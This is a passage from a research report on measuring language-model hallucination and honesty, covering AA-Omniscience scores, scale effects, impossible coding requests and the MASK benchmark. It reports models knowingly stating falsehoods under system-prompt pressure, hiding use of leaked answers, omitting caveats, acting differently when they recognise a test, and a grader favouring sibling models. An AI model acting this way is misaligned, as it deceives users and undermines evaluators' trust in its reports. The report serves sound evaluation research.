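Search evidence can be wrong too. FActScore assumes that its source doesn't contradict itself, but Min and colleagues found a Wikipedia article that listed one award for a first-time director in a table and several in the text. Huang and colleagues note that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so a claim can have a source and still conflict with what most specialists think. A checker that stops at the first page that supports a claim will miss such conflicts.

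Other claims are true, but a checker can't reach any evidence for them. The records of Dorrin's years in Toronto may exist only in a university archive. Min and colleagues sorted 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims by type. In seven, the problem could be found only by reading the whole page, often because Wikipedia didn't mention the fact. One of these seven claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had given money to charity. Counting true claims as errors because the checker can't find evidence makes a model look less accurate than it is. In training, it would also teach the model to leave out facts that few people have written about.

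### What people add and what they cost

People can notice problems that a count of supported claims doesn't measure. Min and colleagues point to a ChatGPT-era biography of Mary I of England that was nearly all correct but never explained how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. FActScore also gives every claim equal weight, while a human editor would worry more about a wrong cause of death than a wrong middle name.

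Having a person check a text of about 150 words costs $4, which is affordable for a sample of a chatbot's answers but not for all of them. Technical work costs far more to check. Huang and colleagues note that one claim in a research report can take hours to check, and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

Expertise doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Huang and colleagues asked PhD-level specialists to check reports in their own fields, and hid claims with known answers among the rest. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four fifths of these contained planted errors, so the specialists must have misjudged between about a quarter and a half of the errors.

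The specialists did much better as referees. When an automated checker disagrees with the current verdict, it has to submit evidence, and a specialist decides which side has the better case. After four rounds with increasingly capable checkers, accuracy on the hidden claims reached 90.9%. Specialists review only the disputed claims, which takes less work than checking everything again. But if the checker and the current verdict share an error, the specialist never sees the claim.

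## Do larger models know better what they do not know?

Models' answers would need less checking if models got better at recognising gaps in their knowledge as they grew. Larger models store more facts and so have fewer gaps, but researchers disagree about how they handle the gaps that remain. A larger model might notice more often that it lacks an answer, or it might just guess more fluently.

Most tests record only whether a model declined to answer, so a change in its habits can look like a change in its self-knowledge.

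### When larger models looked worse

In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. The best version of GPT-3 was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful.

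This doesn't show that larger models were worse at recognising their gaps. A model that learns its training text more thoroughly also learns the myths in it, and repeats them as confidently as anything else. The scoring favoured small models, because a vague or irrelevant reply counted as truthful and small models gave more of those. The researchers had also dropped many questions that the largest GPT-3 answered correctly, which lowered its score. On ordinary trivia in the same format, larger models did better.

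Post-training then changed the trend. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA after pretraining, but much better after further training on human feedback.

Lexin Zhou and colleagues argued more broadly in *Nature* in 2024 that larger models can be less reliable. They gave GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models tasks such as sums, anagrams and geography questions, and sorted the replies into correct, incorrect and avoidant. The newer models answered more questions correctly but avoided far fewer, so their failures were mostly plausible wrong answers. People who checked the answers often missed the errors.

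The evidence that the models of 2023 guessed more than earlier ones is good, but it is harder to tell how much of this came from size. The newer models were usually both larger and more heavily post-trained, and the common tests at the time gave no credit for abstaining. The replies counted as avoidant also included off-topic ones, so the earlier models had not necessarily recognised that they didn't know the answer.

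### A year of AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience gives the best record of what has happened since, because it counts wrong answers and abstentions separately. An AI agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Jackson and colleagues removed ambiguous questions and tested the rest on models from several laboratories to make sure the questions were hard enough. A model would therefore make fewer errors on the questions people usually ask.

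When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of the 36 models had a net score above zero. Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the best net score to 13, mainly because it was 14 points more accurate than the previous leader, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

By October 2026, many of the questions had become too easy. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, where Jackson and colleagues work, replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed the easy questions and the 600 it had published, corrected others and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

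The table shows some of the leading models. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracies and either net scores or hallucination rates. The hallucination rates of the two Fable models are calculated from their published accuracies and net scores.

| Model | Test | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | v1, November 2025 | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 |
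| Claude 4.1 Opus | v1, November 2025 | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | v1, November 2025 | 54% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | v1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | v1.1, December 2026 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, leads on both accuracy and net score in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The gap between the two figures, 79 − 67, is the share of questions it gets wrong, about 12%. It fails to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. (Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be about 6 points higher or lower.)

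Anthropic's models now give far fewer wrong answers than a year ago. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2, wrong answers fell from 31% to 12% of all questions, while the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly) rose from 48% to 57%. At the older model's hallucination rate, Fable 5.2 would have answered about 10% of questions wrongly. On these figures, the whole improvement comes from knowing more, as the defenders of scale would expect, and none from abstaining more readily. The comparison is rough, since the questions have changed and the ones Fable 5.2 still misses may be unusually tempting to guess at.

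Google's recent models have changed in the opposite way. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both have hallucination rates of about 4%, compared with 88% for Gemini 3 Pro. The next lowest rate is 8%, for LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters. In Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 results on the old version, the similarly small MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. A small model can get such a rate by declining to answer almost every question, so a low rate alone is weak evidence of self-knowledge. The Gemini result is more interesting because Carbon also answers many questions correctly.

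### Does Gemini's caution cost correct answers?

If Yona and colleagues are right, a model can avoid nearly all its errors only by withholding many answers it would have got right. Carbon is a good test of this.

Published figures put Carbon's accuracy between 45% and about 65%. The lower limit comes from Voss (2026). *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* reports that 4.2% was the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% right. The upper limit comes from the current ranking, in which three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top three net scores, the lowest of which is 64. With a hallucination rate of 4.2%, Carbon would score above 64 and be in the top three if it got much more than 65% right.

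Out of 100 questions, Carbon gives about 2 wrong answers and Fable 5.2 gives 12, but Carbon also gives 14 to 34 fewer right answers. Resolving the dispute depends on how many of those Carbon could have answered correctly.

A simple model shows what the different possibilities would imply. Suppose that Carbon has a confidence score for every answer, that the scores for right and wrong answers form two bell curves of equal width, and that it answers only above some threshold. Let K be the share of questions it would get right if it answered everything, A the share it does get right, and W the share it gets wrong. Then

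d = z(A/K) − z(W/(1 − K))

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, z is its inverse, and d is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations. If K is 79%, A is 45% and W is 2.3%, then d is 0.18 + 1.23, or about 1.4, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

| Right if Carbon answered everything (K) | AUROC if its accuracy is 45% | AUROC if its accuracy is 65% |
|---|---|---|
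| 70% | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 79% | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.88 |

Carbon's AUROC could be as low as 0.70, the bottom of Yona and colleagues' usual range of 0.70 to 0.85, only if it knew about 90% of the answers, and no model has yet got more than 79% right. If Carbon knows no more than Fable 5.2, its AUROC is at least 0.84. Carbon therefore probably discriminates better than most of the older models did, which makes the older models' results look less like a permanent limit.

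The same method gives a plausible AUROC of about 0.81 for an older model, GPT-5-mini, using Kalai and colleagues' SimpleQA figures. This is within the earlier range, but it assumes that the model answered every question when told to guess.

We can't tell from this calculation what share of its right answers Carbon withholds out of caution. If it knows the answers to 79% of the questions but gives them for only 45%, it withholds 43% of its right answers, not far from the 52% in Yona and colleagues' simulation. If it knows 70% and gives 65%, it withholds only 7%. Anyone with access to the model could find out by asking the same questions again and requiring a guess.

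Google has a commercial reason to make its models cautious, even if they then give fewer correct answers. AA-Omniscience counts for 15% of Artificial Analysis' general ranking of models, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. Fable 5.2, with an accuracy of 79% and a hallucination rate of 57%, gets about 10 of these 15 points (10 × 0.79 + 5 × 0.43). A model with a 4% hallucination rate would get as many with an accuracy of only 53%. Kalai and colleagues asked for something close to this, a widely followed ranking that gives credit for abstaining. The change in Gemini fits their theory, but that doesn't prove the ranking caused the change.

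### Caution can fall as models improve

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a model that was less cautious than its predecessor. On the public AA-Omniscience questions, Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was 57, slightly lower than Mythos 5's, but the difference was within the margin of error.

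Mythos 5.1 declined only about 2% of the questions, so it must have got about 78% right and 21% wrong. The net score hardly changed between the two models, so the additional wrong answers roughly cancelled out the additional right ones. A model would get this result by answering more questions on which it had about an even chance of being right. The net score gives developers no reason to prevent that, because at a 50% chance of being right, answering scores the same on average as declining.

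Fable 5.1 did less well in independent testing, with 67% right and 24% wrong on the full test. The grading differed, since Anthropic's version had no category for partly correct answers. Mythos 5.1 may also have been trained on some of the public questions, because they went online in November 2025 and its training data runs to June 2026.

Mythos 5.1 was less cautious about facts, but in Anthropic's automated audit it was also less likely than earlier models to misreport the contents of files or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. These errors concern information in the model's context, so they may have little to do with whether it recognises a gap in its memory.

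Other Anthropic releases have gone the other way. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6, and Li found that Claude Opus 4.8 refused more questions than Opus 4.6. If growing capability alone determined how often a model abstains, successive models from one company should not move in both directions, so changes in post-training are a more likely cause.

Rankings within a generation also show that more knowledgeable models are not always more cautious. Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. In November 2025, Anthropic's small Claude 4.5 Haiku had about half the hallucination rate of the more capable Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.1 Opus. Among models with published sizes, Jackson and colleagues noted that Llama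 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, had a better net score than versions of Kimi K2, which are larger, because it guessed less.

### Impossible requests and invented packages

In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) wrote 270 programming requests that nobody could satisfy and gave them to 17 open models with 6.7 to 671 billion parameters. A model passed if it refused, pointed out the problem or, where possible, offered a real alternative. It failed if it wrote code that relied on something false, even if it first warned that the request might be impossible.

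Some requests asked for something a known theoretical limit rules out, such as an exact count of the distinct items in a stream using a fixed amount of memory. Others named something plausible that doesn't exist, such as a software package. The rest included misspelled package names and altered versions of familiar problems. The researchers also wrote 91 requests that differed only slightly from the impossible ones but could be solved, to detect models that refused too often.

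Claude Opus 4.6 judged the responses and agreed with human labels on 94% of a sample of 138. Overall, the models wrote unfounded code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. The table shows how often they failed by model size. Packages are a subset of the plausible inventions.

| Model size | All requests | Theoretical limits | Plausible inventions | Invented JavaScript and Rust packages |
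|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters or fewer | 77% | 84% | 88% | 100% |
| 14 to 32 billion | 51% | 49% | 71% | 90% |
| 80 billion or more | 40% | 32% | 61% | 85% |

Larger models were much better at recognising theoretical impossibilities, but they still invented details for most of the nonexistent packages. When a user in a hurry asked how to use a JavaScript package called dotenv-vault-lite, which doesn't exist, 16 of the 17 models answered as if it did. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest, supplied an installation command, several options and a security tip. Such answers are dangerous because an attacker can register the package's name and publish malicious code under it.

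The difference probably comes from the training text. Textbooks and forums repeatedly explain that certain problems have no solution, so a larger model can learn this as it learns any other fact. But no document lists every package name that doesn't exist. To recognise an invented package, a model has to infer that it isn't real from having no memory of it, and a real package that rarely appeared in training could be just as unfamiliar.

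Models also seem to rely on how a name looks. They caught 86% of misspelled package names but invented details for 94% of the correctly spelled fictional JavaScript packages. Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature, which was active on "Michael Joordan", might be how models catch misspellings. A name built from familiar words in the usual style may not activate a similar feature.

Dasu and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at recognizing what is impossible but not at recognizing what doesn't exist. The second claim is a little too strong, because failures on requests about plausible but invented things also fell with size, from 88% to 61%, though the trend narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent effect of size may come from better training, because the small models date from 2023 and 2024 and the large ones from 2025 and 2026. Gemma 4, a 2026 model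 with 31 billion parameters, failed on 29% of all requests, while DeepSeek-V3.2, which is over 20 times larger, failed on 53%.

The cleanest comparison is between gpt-oss 20B and gpt-oss 120B, which OpenAI trained in much the same way. Both failed on 46% of the requests. The larger model failed slightly less often on theoretical limits (26%, against 30% for the smaller one) and about as often on plausible inventions (80% against 79%).

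Caution led to almost no loss of useful answers here, unlike on questions about facts. Across all 17 models, only one of the 1,547 responses to solvable requests was a wrongful refusal, so developers have room to teach models to refuse more often before losing many useful answers. The wording also mattered, with models failing on 64% of requests for an example for internal documents but only 43% of those from someone learning the language. Models may be less likely to challenge a request that sounds like settled work.

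Larger and newer models showed more signs of doubt. The two oldest of the weaker models added a warning to 4% of their failures, while the three best models did so for 29%. When they gave a warning, models wrote that the thing might not exist and then used it anyway. This supports the view that models sometimes have a useful signal and don't act on it, although two thirds of all failures came with no warning.

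### Reasoning training and reasoning effort

Many recent models reason at length before answering, and developers train them mainly by rewarding correct final answers. This can make them less likely to abstain. In *AbstentionBench* (2025), Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, many of which had no definite answer. Some rested on a false premise, some were about things nobody knows, and some were maths problems with a necessary number removed.

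Larger models were little better than smaller ones at abstaining. Reasoning training made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in maths and science, its usual subjects. Rewarding the final answer encourages a model to fill in a missing number instead of pointing out that it is missing. A carefully written prompt helped, but the researchers doubted that it fixed the underlying problem.

Dasu and colleagues found something similar. A reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, failed on 68% of the impossible requests, while Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same size but doesn't reason before answering, failed on 37%. Qwen2.5-Coder also specialises in code, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. The model with the fewest failures, MiniMax-M3, does reason first, but on 28 of the study's 361 requests it used its entire output allowance without answering.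 With eight times the allowance, it finished 23 of them.

The harm doesn't seem inevitable. Arora and colleagues' training, described earlier, also used reinforcement learning on maths problems, but it made abstention much more selective because the objective discouraged errors, so the reward seems to matter more than the reasoning.

The effect of reasoning effort, meaning how long a trained model works on each question, is easier to isolate because the weights stay the same. On AA-Omniscience v1.1, raising Fable 5.2 from high to maximum effort increased its accuracy from 77% to 79% and its net score from 64 to 67. Its wrong answers therefore fell from about 13% to 12% of questions, but its hallucination rate stayed at about 57%. The extra reasoning helped it recall a few more facts but made no visible difference to how often it guessed when it couldn't recall the answer.

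Carbon may become less cautious when it reasons more. At medium effort it has the lowest hallucination rate on the test, but at high effort it isn't among the lowest three, so its rate there is presumably at least 8%. This fits Franzen's report in *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (2026) that Carbon hallucinated more than Argon at Carbon's launch, when Artificial Analysis ran it at high effort. More reasoning gives a model more chances to recall the answer, but also to reach a wrong one and accept it. High effort was still worthwhile by the firm's own measure, since Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) ranked Carbon at that setting first on AA-Omniscience.

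### Separating size from training

Most comparisons of small and large models also vary the training data, post-training and year of release, but a few come close to varying one factor at a time.

| Comparison | Main difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B and 120B | Size | Both failed on 46% of impossible coding requests |
| Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B | Training | 30% and 59% of responses hallucinated, with equal knowledge |
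| Claude Fable 5.2 at high and maximum effort | Reasoning effort | Hallucination rate of about 57% at both |

The second row comes from *KGHaluBench*. These are only three comparisons, on different tests, but they suggest that training affects guessing much more than size does. Yeom and colleagues' results also suggest this, since size increased models' confidence in their errors mainly after post-training.

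Size may still affect how well a model can tell which of its answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues tested models from 800 million to 52 billion parameters that Anthropic had trained in the same way, and found that the larger ones were better at predicting which of their answers were right. On SimpleQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2024, GPT-4o and o1-preview were better calibrated than their smaller "mini" versions, though all four were overconfident.

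Larger models seem to have somewhat better information about their own gaps, and post-training seems to determine how much they use it. This would explain why self-knowledge improved with size in Kadavath and colleagues' experiments, while abstention rates have since risen and fallen from one release to the next. But those experiments are four years old, and the larger models may have done better partly because more of the questions were easy for them. If a model knows all the famous facts and none of the obscure ones, it can predict which questions it will get right just from how famous the facts are.

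A controlled experiment could separate these effects:

1. Train models of at least three sizes on the same data. Olmo 3 would be a good starting point because its developers have published so much of how they made it.
2. Give each size several kinds of post-training, with and without credit for abstaining, and with and without training in reasoning. For each model, work out afresh which facts it knows. Otherwise the small models would learn to answer questions beyond their knowledge, and the large ones to decline questions they could answer.
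3. Ask every question twice, once with permission to abstain and once requiring an answer and a confidence score. The second run would show how many right answers the model had withheld. Repeat both at low and high reasoning effort.
4. Compare the sizes on questions of equal difficulty for each of them, such as sets on which each model is right half the time when it has to answer. These would be fairly well-known facts for a small model and obscure ones for a large one.
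5. For each model, plot the share of right answers lost against the share of wrong answers avoided.

If larger models are better at separating the questions they can answer from those they can't, they should lose fewer right answers for the same reduction in errors, even on these matched questions. If scale only adds facts, the curves of right answers lost against errors avoided should be the same for all sizes, and post-training would only move each model along its curve. If abstention training shifts the curve itself, it would be teaching models to use a signal they had not been using, and the gain should be largest at the sizes where the most information was going unused.

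## Can honesty be measured separately from knowledge?

A wrong answer alone doesn't show that a model was dishonest. Suppose a model writes that the US poverty rate in 2020 was 4%, when the true figure was 11.4%. It may have learned the wrong figure. It may have learned no figure and produced a plausible one. Or it may give 11.4% when asked neutrally, but 4% when asked for a flattering press release. A test that only checks answers against the facts would mark the 4% answer wrong in all three cases, although only the third is a lie.

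To measure honesty separately from knowledge, a tester has to find out what the model answers when it has no reason to misstate the facts. Ren and colleagues built the MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) benchmark to do this.

### How MASK works

MASK has 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each is built around a proposition with a blank to fill in, such as the 2020 poverty rate. The test has four steps.

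1. Apply pressure. The model gets a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact, such as a request for a press release from an official who wants good news.
2. Ask neutrally. The researchers put the question to the model three times without the pressure. If the proposition is a yes-or-no matter, they add two indirect questions to check that the model's answers fit together.
3. Extract the answers. A second language model turns each reply into a value for the blank. A vague reply such as "some people say" counts as no answer.
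4. Compare. A program checks the statement made under pressure against the neutral answer, which stands for the model's belief. It also checks the belief against the true value.

Here is how MASK would score some invented replies about the poverty rate.

| Neutral answers | Under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% each time | 4% | Lie | Accurate |
| 15% each time | 15% | Honest | Inaccurate |
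| 15% each time | 11.4% | Lie | Inaccurate |
| 11.4% each time | Avoids giving a figure | Evasive, not a lie | Accurate |
| 9%, 12% and 17% | 4% | No belief, not a lie | No belief |

The honesty score is 1 minus the share of all examples on which the model lies. It doesn't depend on the true value, so a mistake in the reference answers would affect only the accuracy score.

People wrote the pressure prompts by hand because prompts written by a language model were poor and repetitive. The prompts could not offer new evidence, since that might change what the model believes. They also could not be obviously silly, like a request to say that the Moon is made of cheese.

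*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six kinds of pressure. Four are requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, write disinformation, or stand by a falsehood the model has already told. The fifth is a situation in which lying about a well-known fact would be useful. In the sixth, the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) contains private facts and encourages the model to tell the user something else. Testers don't have to ask what the model believes in this last case, because the facts are in the prompt. It separates honesty from knowledge most cleanly, since a small model has the same information as a large one.

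### Accuracy, honesty and scale

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. No leading model was openly honest on more than 46% of the examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's honesty score of about 73% is the share of examples on which it did not lie, so at least 27 percentage points of that score come from examples on which it was evasive or had no consistent belief.

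The researchers compared both scores with the amount of computation used to train 27 models from five families. Models trained with more computation tended to know more but also to lie more. Spearman's rank correlation with training computation was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty, on a scale from 1, when two rankings match exactly, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other.

The honesty result is weaker evidence against larger models than it seems, because a model can lie on MASK only if it has a belief to contradict. Larger models gave consistent answers to neutral prompts more often, so they had more beliefs they could lie about. The effect can be seen by comparing two hypothetical models.

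| Model | Examples with a consistent belief | Lies when it has a belief | Lies among all examples | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Large | 90% | 40% | 36% | 64% |

Both models are equally willing to lie, but the large one scores 16 points lower because it knows more. Dividing the number of lies by the number of examples where the model has a belief would correct this. In a separate analysis, Ren and colleagues left out the examples where the model had no belief. They found that models lied less if they more strongly preferred honest outcomes, such as returning a lost wallet, to dishonest ones, such as falsifying a financial report. This relationship was weaker when they included the no-belief examples.

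Even with this flaw, the results are evidence against the idea that greater knowledge makes a model more honest. Ren and colleagues attribute high honesty scores mainly to design choices and fine-tuning. They also raised the scores of two small Llama 2 models by 12 and 9 points just by adding an instruction to be honest and truthful. Such an instruction can't teach a model facts, so something other than knowledge must have changed.

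To check MASK's lie labels, the researchers also asked GPT-4o whether it had lied in its responses to the pressure prompts. They asked this outside the role it had been playing. Excluding evasive replies, its answers agreed with the benchmark's labels 83.6% of the time. This supports the labels, though a model's account of its own conduct is weak evidence by itself.

### Recent Claude models under pressure

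Anthropic now reports MASK scores in its system cards, the documents that describe its tests of new models. The April 2026 figures come from a summary, *Honesty & Hallucinations*, and the later ones come from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

| Model | MASK honesty score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | About 91% |
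| Claude Opus 5 | About 95% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | About 85% |

All of these are well above Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 73%, although that score came from the full set of examples and Anthropic uses only the public ones. More capable models therefore don't necessarily lie more. But Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, gave more correct answers to factual questions than Mythos 5 and had a lower honesty score.

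According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is more willing than other recent Claude models to state something it knows is untrue, if a system prompt asks for it and the model thinks the falsehood would do little harm. Examples include claims that the Moon landing was faked and that aliens built the pyramids. In its written reasoning, the model recognised that the claim was false and then made it anyway. That is much better evidence of a knowing falsehood than a wrong date on a trivia test. (Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November, as it announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

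It is harder to say whether each of these falsehoods is a lie. Under the definition Ren and colleagues use, a liar also intends someone to accept the statement as true. They built that intent into the scenarios but didn't check for it in each reply. Someone who requests an essay arguing that the Moon landing was faked knows it was written to order, but people who later read it online may not. A model that refused every such request would score well on MASK but would be of no use to a novelist.

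MASK also leaves out lies of omission, but another test in the same system card covers one kind. Anthropic gave its models programming tasks in which the solution was already in the files, for example in a newer version of the software. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Opus 5 did so even more often despite its much better MASK score, so a model that won't contradict its beliefs may still hide where its work came from.

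### What counts as a belief

MASK uses a model's neutral answers as a proxy for its beliefs, which nobody can observe directly. Ren and colleagues defend the word "belief" by citing research on models' internal representations. For example, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello kept track of the positions on the board. They also argue that a model that believes Paris is the capital of France will use that fact when someone asks for directions to the capital. Their own test, though, relies on whether a few answers are consistent.

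Consistency is an imperfect sign of belief. A model that gives the same guess 60% of the time will repeat it three times in a row in about 22% of cases (0.6<sup>3</sup>), and MASK could then record the guess as a belief. MASK could also miss a belief if the model can recall a fact only when the question is worded in a certain way. Facts that have changed cause another problem, because a retrained model may accept both the old and new answers.

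A model's stated confidence is another possible guide to what it believes, but post-training affects how the model expresses that confidence. Yona and colleagues found that the confidence leading models express only loosely matches the consistency of their answers, so a model may sound certain about an answer that it would contradict if asked again.

Probes read a model's internal activity, so they don't depend on what it outputs. But most probes are trained on answers marked right or wrong, so they may detect what is true or plausible rather than what the model believes. If so, they don't measure honesty separately from knowledge.

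The bus example from the work on hidden knowledge shows how these methods can disagree. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76% as the maker of the Volvo B58, while a probe ranked "Volvo" first. If the model's answers were independent, it would answer "BMW" three times in a row about 44% of the time, and in those cases MASK would register BMW as its belief. If the model then answered "Volvo" under pressure, the answer would be scored as a lie on MASK, though someone who trusted the probe would consider it truthful.

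Anthropic has tried to describe a model's beliefs in words with a natural language autoencoder, which takes the model's internal activity at one token and writes an explanation of it. Another Claude model then looks for places where the explanation differs from what the first model wrote. The explanations can be wrong, but in some transcripts they suggested that Mythos 5.1 thought a caveat was important and left it out. These cases came mostly from an early version of the model and from transcripts already flagged as concerning, so they don't show how common the behaviour is.

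None of these methods can detect a model that has learned to repeat a falsehood under all conditions. If a developer trained a model to deny some fact in every conversation, its neutral answers would match its statements under pressure, and MASK would classify the denial as an honest mistake. A probe might find the truth only if training had left some trace of it.

MASK's largest gap is that it can't test honesty when a model doesn't know the answer, because the model has no belief to compare with its reply. Such a model can still mislead by stating a guess as fact, so honesty here means expressing the right amount of doubt. Testers can measure this without reference answers by comparing the doubt expressed in a reply with how much the model's answers vary when it is asked again. On this measure, the small Llama model that Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained beat Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was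 far more accurate. Honesty about uncertainty can therefore also be measured separately from knowledge, as long as repeated answers are a fair guide to how sure the model is.

### The denominator problem

A hallucination rate is a poor substitute for these measures. It is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly. That group of questions changes as the model learns more facts, so the rate can rise even when the model has improved in every way that matters to its users.

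Two hypothetical models take a test of 100 questions. Of the questions it can't answer, each model guesses at a quarter of those about unfamiliar names and three quarters of those about familiar names, such as what year a famous university was founded. All their guesses are wrong.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 76 |
| Missed, unfamiliar name | 40 (10 guesses) | 8 (2 guesses) |
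| Missed, familiar name | 20 (15 guesses) | 16 (12 guesses) |
| Wrong answers in total | 25 | 14 |
| Abstentions | 35 | 10 |
| Hallucination rate | 42% | 58% |
| Net score | 15 | 62 |

The newer model gives 11 fewer wrong answers and is no more likely to guess on any given question. Its hallucination rate is higher only because it has learned the answers to most of the questions it would otherwise have declined, so most of the questions it still can't answer are ones it tends to guess at. This may partly explain why the hallucination rates of Anthropic's best models on AA-Omniscience rose over the past year while their wrong answers fell.

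A fairer comparison would use only the questions that both models miss. If the newer model retains all of the older one's knowledge, there are 24 such questions, and each model guesses at 14. The rate is 58% for both, which correctly shows that their guessing habits are the same.

The hallucination rate can also fall when a model makes just as many false statements. If the newer model declined 26 questions that it could have answered correctly, it would still give 14 wrong answers, but the number of questions it didn't answer correctly would rise from 24 to 50. Its hallucination rate would therefore drop from 58% to 28%.

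### Faults in the tests

Wrong reference answers distort hallucination rates most for the best models. If 3 of 100 reference answers are wrong, a model that knows every true answer will score 97% for accuracy but have a hallucination rate of 100%, because all three of its "misses" count as false answers. Google researchers released SimpleQA Verified in 2025 partly because of errors like these in SimpleQA. They cut the test from 4,326 questions to 1,000 by removing duplicates, balancing the topics and checking the answers against their sources. Benchmarks need more of this checking as models improve, because a growing share of apparent errors will be errors in the test.

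Most of these tests also rely on a language model to grade the replies. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 MASK examples by hand, and their automated grader agreed with 86.4% of the labels. That grader is accurate enough to show that Grok 2 lied more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it would be unreliable for ranking two models that both score above 90%, unless its errors happened to cancel out. Graders may also be biased towards certain models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 judged bad behaviour more leniently when told that another Claude model was responsible, although the difference was only 0.1 points on a 10-point scale.

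Public test questions can end up in training data. A model may then memorise the answers to a factual test. On MASK, it might learn to resist the particular requests in the test without becoming more honest elsewhere. Ren and colleagues therefore keep 500 examples private. If a model scored much better on the public examples than on the private ones, that would suggest it had learned the public examples in training. Anthropic has published scores only for the public examples, so this comparison can't be made from them.

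A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Ren and colleagues avoided names such as "ABC Company" and "John Doe" in their prompts because they worried that a model would detect that nobody was really going to be deceived. When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.1's internal activity, it found cases in which the model seemed to represent a scenario as fake and refusal as the expected response, but complied anyway. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look worse than it would be with real users, as well as better.

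The wording of the instructions can greatly change how often a model declines to answer. In experiments by Zong and colleagues, one plain instruction to admit uncertainty made Llama 3 8B decline almost every question, although its knowledge hadn't changed. The AA-Omniscience prompt includes an invitation to abstain, which a typical user's prompt doesn't, so a low hallucination rate on that test may partly reflect how well a model follows instructions. Testers can address this by publishing the prompt and reporting results for several versions, including one that requires an answer.

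### Asking the same question again

A model can answer a question correctly one day and wrongly the next, and a single test run can miss this. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked for such changes in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026. It asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff marked by hand the replies to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

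Full Fact scored chatbots on consistency, alongside factuality, transparency, timeliness and civic responsibility. A consistent chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and when the question is reworded. Many answers were reliable, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims associated with the more sensitive questions. However, some presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one where a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

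These findings are useful because they come from an independent organisation and concern questions that people really ask. But 22 questions are too few for a precise ranking, and it's hard to tell why an answer changed. The chatbot may have been guessing, its developer may have updated it, or a search may have found a different page. Sometimes the right answer changes, which is why Full Fact marks timeliness separately. Consistent answers aren't necessarily correct either, since a chatbot can repeat the same mistake every day.

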